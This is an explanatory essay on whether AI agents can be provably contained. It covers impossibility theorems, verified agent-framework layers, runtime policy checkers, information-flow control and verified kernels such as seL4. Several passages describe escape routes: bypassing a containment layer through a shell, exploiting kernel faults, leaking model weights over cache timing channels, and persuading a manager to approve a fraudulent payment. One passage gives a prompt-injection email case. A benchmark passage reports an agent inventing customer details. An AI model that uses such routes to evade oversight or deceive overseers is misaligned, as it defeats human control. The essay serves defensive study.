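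Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. If the rule is "never perform this forbidden action", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. But no kind of machine-checkable evidence can prove every safe program safe. One of the paper's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program tests the even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, and running it for a million steps without a violation doesn't prove it safe.

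The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for real machines, but even one million bits give 2^1,000,000 states, too many to step through. A time limit also makes every rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly the full time limit on some programs.

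### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI system far more capable than any person. The paper calls a system containable if a control strategy stops it from acting on the world when its program would harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The proof uses the same two-step program, with "harm humans" in place of "open keys.txt". A procedure that could decide, for every such program, whether it harms humans would solve the halting problem.

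"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies the halting problem to superintelligence by assuming that such a system must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language includes an explicit operation that harms humans. It concludes that no single algorithm can contain the system in every case, and that any practical method has to accept some error rate.

The weakest step is the inference that a system that can run any program is as hard to judge as all programs together. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, points out that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express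 any computation. But engineers have verified operating systems written in such languages, which can express provable programs as well as unprovable ones.

Giving harm its own instruction creates another problem for the argument, because a controller can then let every program run and refuse that instruction when a program reaches it, without predicting anything. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects to monitoring because nobody can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This is true of harm in general, since a payment order can be routine or can fund a crime, but a controller can block a listed instruction without deciding whether it will cause harm.

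### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) makes broader claims. It defines a system as safe if the function the system computes belongs to a chosen set. That set can be any that includes some computable functions and excludes others. The paper assumes that a general AI system can express any computation and rewrite itself.

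According to the preprint, safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system because someone could in principle search every case, although the search may be hopelessly long. Its impossibility result for finite systems rules out a certificate that covers every possible finite configuration. Most operators don't need such a certificate because they run their agents on particular machines, as a hospital does.

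The argument about self-modification has a gap between its proof and its conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one change would preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The preprint concludes that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after a change. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

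The preprint's own example contradicts this. There, "safe" means answering every input, and the change removes every answer except the one for input 0. No program is safe after that change, so anyone who knows that a system is safe now can be certain that it will become unsafe. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe before the change.

A weaker claim does hold, because under other rules of self-modification every general checker would fail, even if it started with systems known to be safe. But designers can choose the rule. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of changes, though such a system would be less able to improve itself. Designers can also reject any change that comes without a proof.

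### Never making a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

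Suppose system A judges whether programs always stop, and someone gives it this program:

> Ask A whether this program always stops. If A answers "yes", run forever. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "yes", the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it. The program therefore stops. A person who trusts A can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer. This version assumes that A always gives an answer and isn't random. The full proof removes both assumptions.

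The impossibility result depends mostly on the definition of general intelligence. A single failure on a question built around A's own answer disqualifies A, even if it outperforms people at everything else. The definition of safety also leaves out harms people fear. An agent that silently deletes a hospital's records counts as safe because it has claimed nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan note that real deployments could rely on more practical definitions.

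### Filtering dangerous text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider texts that describe programs, and count such a text as permissible if the program's behaviour is permissible. They conclude from Rice's theorem that no filter can sort all such texts correctly, although they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to machines with limited memory.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove results that do apply to bounded systems. They consider a filter meant to block every prompt that would get a harmful answer from an untrusted model. The filter's builder can query the model but can't see inside it. The filter must run much faster than the model and let most innocent prompts through. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no such filter can tell certain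 harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for filters on answers, in a setting where the harm in an answer is hard to judge, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

The results show that such models exist, but not that ordinary models are like them. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to trust a filter merely because it passed its tests. But their broader conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe goes further than the theorems. The theorems leave open whether a particular filter works for a particular model, and they don't cover developers who can inspect their own model.

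### Proving one program instead of judging them all

No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but, as CSER points out, we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove it safe, and reject any program they can't prove safe. The folder program was simple enough for a proof with three kinds of step.

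A checker that rejects any program it can't prove safe will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that this is unavoidable, because every reliable set of rules leaves out some acceptable program about as long as the rules themselves. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some programs designed to contradict their checker, the difficulty came from the designed programs and was not typical. An AI agent could deliberately write such programs, but a checker that requires a proof would reject them.

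In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that designers build AI systems by starting with a finite set of parts they have proved aligned and combining them only through operations that preserve alignment. Melo and colleagues present this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro, who argue for building controllable general AI from components with proven safety properties.

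The same paper also proposes that every AI system should be guaranteed to halt. A language model computes each step in a fixed amount of time, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever. A counter can end the run after a set number of steps. A "judge function" can then check the output and replace it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable.

The result is weaker than the title suggests, since Melo and colleagues concede that halting only makes alignment decidable and doesn't guarantee it. A language model also has far too many possible inputs to try them all. At 8 bits per character, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible messages of 100 characters. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Agarwal (2026) showed that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known method is fast in every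 case. The judge function avoids this search by checking only the outputs that occur, but Melo and colleagues describe defining it as the main practical difficulty.

### A checker for bounded loops

A small checker can require that every loop fix its number of passes before it starts and that no procedure call itself, directly or through another procedure. Checking these rules only requires reading the code, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

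Every accepted program stops. Instructions outside loops finish, and a loop finishes because it makes a fixed number of passes and each pass finishes. The same argument covers loops inside loops, and it also gives a limit on running time. With three nested loops of at most 1,000 passes each, the innermost instructions run at most a billion times.

| Program | Does it always stop? | Checker's answer | What the engineer can do |
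|---|---|---|---|
| Folder program, with one pass for each name in the path | Yes | Accept | Nothing |
| Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, repeated until the remainder is zero | Yes | Refuse | Set a limit equal to the smaller number, which is always enough |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Nobody knows | Refuse | Stop after a billion numbers and report "none found" |
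| Web server | No, by design | Refuse | Check the code that handles one request |
| Coding agent that works until its tests pass | Depends on the task | Refuse | Limit it to 500 attempts |

The checker rejects Euclid's method, even though it is a useful program that always stops. Limiting the number of passes can fix this without changing the result, because the remainder gets smaller on every pass. But limiting the coding agent to 500 attempts would make it fail at a task it would have completed on attempt 501.

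A program that is certain to stop can still be unsafe, since a program without any loops can open keys.txt in one line. The designer can add a rule that programs may open files only by calling the verified path-checking code. The checker can also confirm this by reading the program, and the folder theorem then applies to every accepted program, still assuming that there are no links. Under the new rule, the checker also rejects a harmless program that opens a permitted file directly.

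With rules like these, a checker can decide whether a program is written correctly, and safety follows if it is. A trained neural network lacks this advantage because nobody wrote its billions of numerical parameters to make a proof easier.

### Which claims survive

For misuse, the theorems support the claim that no filter can correctly judge every program-like text by what it would do, and that no method of building external filters that use little compute is guaranteed to work for every model. The reply about design offers little help here. A proof that an answer is harmless would need a model of what the poisoner will do with it, and even the ability to solve the halting problem wouldn't provide one. Without such a model, a chatbot would have to refuse most questions about chemistry.

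For loss of control, the theorems rule out a test that could determine whether any given agent, or any code it writes, will ever break a rule. A regulator therefore can't promise a correct verdict on every system that companies submit. But the theorems don't rule out containment when the rule concerns listed actions, because a controller can block those actions without predicting the agent's behaviour. A checker can also reject code that comes without a proof. Rejection is less of a drawback here than in the chemistry case, because an agent can often add a limit to its loop and resubmit the program.

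Blocking listed actions doesn't meet broader definitions of control, such as Carey and Everitt's, and an agent can still do harm through permitted actions. For example, the hospital's agent may need permission to switch power between wards, and it could use that permission to cut power to intensive care.

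## Verifying the software through which an agent acts

A controller can block a listed action without predicting what an agent will do, so a proof that the controller works can cover every possible agent. Moon and Varshney (2026) formalize this idea as a theorem in *Containment Verification* and apply it to a small piece of real software.

A language model produces only text. A separate program, called an agent framework, reads that text, identifies the action it specifies, and carries it out. If every action must pass through the framework, it serves as the agent's containment layer. The framework is conventional software with source code, so engineers can verify it however large the model is. Moon and Varshney compare it to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

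### Proving a rule for every possible agent

The proof replaces the model with a "havoc oracle", a procedure that can return any action at any time. Moon and Varshney write the oracle without any code inside, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. No code limits what the oracle chooses, so Dafny accepts the proof only if the rule holds for every choice. The result therefore applies whether the model is helpful or trying to escape.

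The interface determines what the oracle can return. A typed action is a request of a predefined type with arguments in a fixed form, such as ReadFile with a path. A small parser converts the model's text into one of these requests, and the model cannot request anything else through the layer.

A boundary event is what the layer does in response to an agent's request. An agent may request keys.txt, but the rule concerns whether the layer reads the file. If the layer refuses, the event has no effect.

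The rule has to be boundary-enforceable, which means that a program can decide it from the action, its arguments and the system's state, without interpreting what a text means. Moon and Varshney write such a rule as a condition

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′)

on the state *s* before the step, the action *a*, the event *e* and the state *s*′ afterwards. "Read no file outside the folder" fits this form, but "never mislead the user" does not.

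A working containment layer contains many details that have nothing to do with the rule. Moon and Varshney therefore prove the rule for a short abstract model of the layer, then prove that the detailed implementation refines it. Refinement requires three things:

- The model and the implementation start in matching states.
- Whenever the implementation responds to an action, the model can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
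- If the model's step obeys the model's rule, the matching step of the implementation obeys the real rule.

The implementation and the model start in matching states, and each step keeps them matched, so for any sequence of actions, the implementation's run corresponds to a run of the model. The model satisfies its rule in every run, so the implementation satisfies the real rule at every step. This is the soundness theorem, and Dafny has checked its proof for the verified software.

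The theorem concerns events inside the layer. To apply it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning the agent can affect the outside only through the verified layer and each such effect appears as an event in the model. If the agent can open its own network connection, the theorem remains true but doesn't restrict what the agent sends over that connection. They leave sandboxing and other isolation to deal with such routes and with faults in the underlying operating system and hardware.

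The trusted base also includes the rule itself, the definitions of "matching", the parser, and Dafny's checker and compiler. It does not include the AI model or its training. Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as models become more capable. The theorem does hold however capable the model is, but a more capable agent is better at finding ways around the layer, so effect exclusivity may become harder to maintain.

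### Four runs on a small framework

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph of steps and a central loop moves from one step to the next. They proved that its verified interface, which has four kinds of action, reads only files under a chosen workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

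Each rule enforces only what it states. The tool rule checks a tool's name, so if the list includes an email tool, the rule doesn't restrict who the agent emails. As formally stated, the file rule requires that each path "starts with" the workspace folder. If that test compares characters instead of whole folder names, it has the same fault that GitLab recorded in the file server for AI agents.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. The researchers tried this in four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. In some runs, they hid the framework's code from the model that wrote the safety rules, to stop it from writing a specification that merely described the code, including its mistakes.

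Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final proof:

- Dafny could read it and found no type errors within 30 seconds.
- A version of the proof with its main content removed failed.
- A version into which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake also failed.

Every specification passed, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and runs in which the model saw the code used 25% to 56% more than the others. Most of the effort therefore went into writing the proofs, and it seems modest for work that used to need specialists. But four runs on a tiny framework are weak evidence of how the method would work on one with dozens of kinds of action, as Moon and Varshney acknowledge.

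One of the successful proofs, for the agent that retrieves documents, didn't cover reading a document, which was the action that most needed a rule. The template for the safety rules had lists for file reads and tool calls, but none for documents. When the model couldn't see the code, it recorded documents in the tool-call list, so the rule about approved tools became a rule about approved documents. When it could see the code, it left the list empty because documents weren't tools.

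The statement "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then vacuously true, meaning that it was true because there were no tool calls. The proof placed no restriction on which documents the agent read, but it passed all three checks, which tested other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the system can reach.

### Payments over £100

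A company might want its agent to obey the rule "payments over £100 need a signed approval". Suppose the agent has four kinds of action: Pay, with a recipient, an amount and an optional approval; ReadInvoice; SendMessage; and Stop. The precise rule is:

> Whenever the layer pays more than £100, the request includes an unused approval for that recipient and amount, with a valid signature under the manager's key.

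When the layer receives a Pay request, it follows these steps:

1. If the amount is £100 or less, make the payment.
2. If it is more, check the signature, the recipient, the amount and the approval's serial number. If everything is in order and the number is new, record the number as used and make the payment.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The proof considers each type of request. ReadInvoice, SendMessage and Stop never produce a payment. A payment of £100 or less can't break the rule, and the layer makes a larger payment only after checking everything the rule requires. None of this depends on why the agent made the request, so the rule holds for any agent.

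This may still not be the rule the company wanted, because an agent can make ten payments of £100 and spend £1,000 without approval. To prevent this, the layer can keep a running total of the day's unapproved payments and make another only if it would not take the total above £100. The total starts at zero and every permitted payment leaves it at or below £100, so it never exceeds the limit.

But if the interface accepts negative amounts, the agent can request a payment of −£500. The total falls to −£500, and a payment of £600 then raises the total to £100, so the layer allows the payment. A tester might never try a negative payment, but the havoc oracle can return one. The proof that no unapproved payment exceeds £100 therefore fails until the engineer excludes negative amounts.

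The oracle can also return any approval, including one with a valid signature that nobody made. The proof therefore shows that a large payment included a valid signature, but not that the manager approved it. To conclude that the manager did, the company must also assume that nobody can forge signatures and that the agent can't obtain the manager's key.

### Adding a command shell

Now suppose the company adds a fifth kind of action, Run, which executes any command on the computer. Coding agents commonly have this feature. If the computer can reach the bank, the agent can log in from the command line and pay £5,000 to anyone.

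If the agent makes a payment through a shell command, the layer may record only that it ran a command. The proof that every recorded payment follows the rule still succeeds, but it may not cover every payment the agent makes. The engineer could treat every command as a possible payment and require proof that it isn't one, but Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every command. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee", which is then only as strong as the limits on the shell.

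The engineer has several options, none of them free:

| Change to the shell | Does the payment rule still cover every payment? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Yes, if the agent has no other route | The agent can do only what the designers foresaw |
| Allow only fixed commands | Yes, if none of them can pay or run the agent's code | Even "run the tests" may run code that the agent wrote |
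| Block commands that contain forbidden words | No | The agent can write the same command differently |
| Run it without network access or bank passwords | Yes, if the isolation holds | The agent can't install software or look things up online |

The last option is often the most practical for a coding agent, but the payment guarantee then depends on the isolation, which needs its own proof or tests.

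### Rule checkers and information labels

Most systems that check agents at runtime lack a fully verified containment layer. They support more kinds of rules than fully verified systems do, but rely on unverified code or another language model for some steps.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Each rule takes milliseconds to run. In tests, hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. They also stopped all hazardous actions by a household robot agent, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.

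The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, which gave the rules an advantage. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules instead, they missed 29% of the hazards. The checks are also ordinary code that nobody has proved correct. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching a program for the delete command, which an agent could disguise.

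*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does include a proof. A language model turns a plain-language request into policy code and formal conditions, asking the user about anything ambiguous. It revises them until a verifier confirms that the code meets the conditions. At runtime, however, another language-model component reads the agent's data and fills in the policy's inputs. If it reads a payment of £1,000 as £100, the proved code will work as specified but approve the wrong amount. The payments layer avoids this step because it checks the same typed amount that it pays.

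*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses proof to judge a record of an agent's actions. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day the flight arrives. The system extracts the trip's cost ($750), the flight's arrival date (16 March) and the hotel booking's start date (15 March). A proof checker then finds that the booking meets the budget but breaks the date rule.

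This method was on average 16.6% more accurate than asking a language model for a verdict. But the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three leading models, so the figure measures agreement with those models. The proof covers only the logic that connects the facts. If the system extracts the wrong arrival date, a valid proof can still support the wrong verdict.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data instead of judging each action separately. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a manager. One email contains hidden instructions to forward private mail to an attacker. FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in the paper, labels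 that email as untrusted and blocks the agent from sending anything to an outside address while the email is in its context, even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

That would make many tasks impossible, so FIDES can hide untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. Another model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as a date. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same arrangement in CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL can run without policies on where data may go, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that it then does not check data flows.

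With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for this kind of attack. *Language-Based Agent Control* later found that all the models it tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, both in CaMeL and in the paper's own system, even with the policies switched off. AgentDojo can therefore no longer measure how much protection the policies add. The better argument for the policies is that they don't rely on the model to resist new attacks.

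Labels also spread. If an agent combines one secret file with nine public ones, the result is labelled secret, and so is everything the agent later derives from it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness depended strongly on how agents were connected and which tools each had. Good design can limit the spread, but someone may still have to decide when to remove a label.

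Costa and colleagues assume that the user's own messages are trustworthy. Their design protects an honest user from an attacker's email, but it isn't meant to stop a user who asks for something harmful.

| System | What it proves or enforces | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Runs the chosen rules before each action | Whether the code for each check is right |
| FIDES | Restricts actions according to the labels on data | Whether the labels are right and the plan is sensible |
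| VeriGuard | Proves that policy code meets written conditions | Whether the conditions and runtime inputs are right |
| FormalJudge | Proves what follows from extracted facts | Whether the facts are right |
| Containment verification | Proves the layer's response to every typed action | Whether the rule is right and effect exclusivity holds |

### Turning plain language into rules

Every system in the table needs someone to write the right rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies including AgentSpec and VeriGuard, concludes that writing them is the main bottleneck.

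The evidence comes from a test in which language models translated plain descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, so about 71% were well-formed descriptions of the wrong problem. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty in these figures as "Very Low", the bottom of their scale, because they come from a single test. GPT-4o is also old, and describing a planning problem isn't the same task as writing a safety rule. I expect current models to do much better. But the kind of mistake matters more than the percentage, because a proof checker can't catch it. If a translation of the payments rule leaves out "unused", the proof will still succeed even though the agent can use one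 approval for ten identical payments.

### Blocking actions without completing the task

The survey also highlights *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested a checker on agents handling simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The trial used two fairly small models, and the checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. The checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully.

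The gap arises partly because the 94% is a rate per request, whereas a single violation makes a whole task unsafe. If an agent makes ten forbidden requests and the checker has a 94% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%. A proved layer would block all ten if its rule covered them.

In the trial, agents without any checker completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely. With a checker that knew the company's rules, they completed between 0% and 4.7% safely. The checker seems to have made little difference to a rate that was already close to zero, so the results don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe success. Agents with the checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, so they cost more to run.

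The most common violation was inventing information. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues propose that an agent may use an identifier only if it has already appeared in the session. A program can enforce this rule at the boundary by searching the session for the identifier, without understanding the conversation. The rule would have stopped the John Doe request, but it wouldn't catch a customer who gives someone else's details.

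Agents also recovered poorly after an action was blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, Agent-C, that lets the task continue by making the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. In tests of Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Text that people read

Without the shell, the payments agent can still use SendMessage to tell the manager that a regular supplier has changed its bank details and needs £5,000 today. If the manager believes this and signs, the layer checks the signature and sends the money to a fraudster, and no action has broken the rule.

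A boundary rule can limit who receives a message, how long it is and how many the agent sends. Labels can also restrict which sources a message draws on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) treats replies to users as labelled outputs, so a system can require a reply to draw only on sources its reader may see. But a message can meet all these limits and still be false or manipulative. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because judging them requires interpreting the text.

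Engineers can make the manager less dependent on the agent's wording by having the layer write the approval request from the arguments of the Pay action. A proof could show that the request names the same amount and account that the layer will pay. The agent then can't disguise a £5,000 payment as one of £500, although it may still persuade the manager to approve the £5,000 through an earlier message.

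Replacing free text with eight fixed messages would leave even less room for persuasion, since each message could carry at most three bits of information. But the agent could not then explain an unusual invoice. An overseer needs explanations to judge an agent's plans, and the agent could use those explanations to mislead the overseer.

A chatbot's only output is text, so when someone asks about a toxin, the boundary event is "send a reply to the user", whether the person is a poisoner or a toxicology student. The two replies may even have the same wording. A boundary rule can restrict a specialised biology model to users on an approved list, but it can't detect whether someone on the list intends to use the answer to poison people.

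## Verifying kernels, isolation and hardware

A containment layer limits an agent only if the agent has no other way out of the computer. That depends on the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which programs can reach the network, the disk or each other's memory. An agent that exploits a fault in the kernel can bypass the layer, even if the layer itself is verified.

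Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which gives 20,000 to 60,000 bugs for 20 million lines. Most may be useless to an attacker, but one exploitable bug is enough. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines because it is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs and isolates those programs from one another.

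### What the proof cost

The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. The group says the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research. Heiser says the correctness proof alone took 11 person-years, and that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

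Heiser also writes that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel is about a thousand times as large as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, verifying it would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting the kernel into a thousand modules would in theory reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total.

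AI may change these figures. The 2026 paper *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a simple Unix-like operating system used for teaching. But xv6 is also small, so this doesn't show how much work it would take to verify something like Linux.

### Correctness, integrity and noninterference

Functional correctness means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Proofs*). But the specification itself can be bad. For example, a kernel that let every program read every file would be functionally correct if its specification allowed that.

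Researchers therefore proved security properties of the specification, which also hold for the code because the code does only what the specification allows. Programs on seL4 use capabilities, which they cannot forge. Each capability combines a reference to an object with a set of access rights. One of the proved properties, integrity, means that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise.

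Noninterference concerns what a program can learn. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, divide a system into partitions, with a policy on which partitions may send information to which. In simplified form, they prove:

> If any two reachable states match for the scheduler, for partition *p* and for every partition from which the policy lets information reach *p* during the next *n* steps, then *p* is still the same in both after *n* steps.

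Suppose Alice's private key is in one partition and an agent is in another, with no permitted flow from the key to the agent. Two runs of the system differ only in the key, which is 1234 in one and 9999 in the other. After any number of steps, the agent's memory and registers are identical in both runs, so nothing the agent computes can depend on the key.

The proof considers one step at a time. If the running partition may inform *p*, the researchers show that the step's effect on *p* depends only on information *p* is allowed to have. If that partition may not inform *p*, the integrity theorem shows that the step leaves *p* unchanged. The theorem assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious, that these programs all cooperate, and that they know the whole system's code. It therefore allows for the worst behaviour, as the havoc oracle does in the proof about agent frameworks.

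The policy can also force information to take a particular route. For example, it can let an agent send data to the network only through a gateway. If the gateway is the containment layer, this provides much of what effect exclusivity requires. The kernel's proof doesn't cover what the gateway passes on, so the containment layer needs its own proof.

While trying to prove noninterference, the researchers found a leak they hadn't explicitly considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If two partitions hold capabilities to the same object, the effect of one deleting its capability depends on whether the other still has one, so they can use deletion to signal to each other. The researchers fixed this by keeping a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one. The theorem applies only to systems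 set up this way. These systems must also switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so programs have to check repeatedly whether a device has data for them.

seL4 also offers a way to stop an agent. The program that handed out memory can revoke every capability derived from it, which destroys an entire subsystem with a single request to the kernel. Like the timed stop rule, this doesn't reach copies on other computers.

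### What the kernel proofs leave out

seL4's list of assumptions excludes about 1,200 lines of boot code, which load the kernel and put it into its starting state. The proofs also cover only one processor core, although Heiser reports work on a version for several. And they don't cover timing.

Two programs that aren't permitted to communicate may still be able to do so through a shared cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One program fills the cache or leaves it alone, and the other times its own memory accesses to find out which. Suppose they can pass one bit each time the processor switches between them, 100 times a second. They could leak a 256-bit secret key in under three seconds, but would need about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

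An operating system can close timing channels if the hardware lets it either divide each cache between programs or clear it between turns. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the Intel-compatible and Arm processors his group evaluated lacked instructions to clear some of this cached state. He describes a prototype processor with the missing features, built with ETH Zürich and based on the open RISC-V design. The proof that seL4 can use them to prevent timing leaks is still in progress.

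Sison also notes that nobody has proved that the kernel's specification matches its reference manual. Programmers rely on the manual's description of each request, so they may expect behavior the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The combined state of the main proofs, from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page and the later seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, is:

| Processor type | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code matches the C code |
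|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, without an optimised message path | Not listed | Not listed |

Each entry applies to particular boards and settings. The security proofs do not cover Intel and AMD processors, which are common in data centres. None of the verified configurations covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. This matters because graphics processors, which run most large models, access memory directly. An operator can avoid that problem by running the agent's tools on a separate computer that has no graphics processor.

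The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, although people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a defect that could crash even a verified configuration, because it was in cache-handling code that the proofs assume is correct.

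### Containers, virtual machines and cloud isolation

Agents usually run in containers or virtual machines. Programs in a container share the host's kernel, so their isolation depends on every part of that kernel they can reach. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the computer among the virtual machines and keeps them apart. To escape a virtual machine, an agent has to find a fault in the hypervisor, which usually offers less to attack than a shared kernel.

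seL4 can act as a hypervisor, so an agent could keep its familiar Linux tools inside a virtual machine while a small verified gateway runs outside it. Building such a system is still hard. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system or drivers. LionsOS, a system built on seL4, supplies many of these as separate components, most of them under 500 lines. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux.

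Cloud companies have started to verify isolation too. In *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), Amazon announced a component that separates customers' virtual machines on its Graviton5 servers. Amazon has since made it available on all of these servers, and InfoQ (2026) reports that they are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified hypervisor isolation.

Amazon kept the verified part, the Nitro Isolation Engine, small. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, the existing hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but the new engine checks any action that involves them. The proof has more than 330,000 lines. The PLDI tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists functional correctness and isolation among the properties proved. Isolation stops an AI agent from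 reading another customer's memory, but it doesn't limit what the agent sends through its own network connection.

Neutrality, a European company, is building a similar cloud platform called Atoll on seL4.

Confidential virtual machines address a different threat, the computer's host. AMD's version encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs of its confidentiality and integrity. This could protect model weights from a dishonest cloud operator. It wouldn't contain an agent running inside the virtual machine, because it restricts only the host's access.

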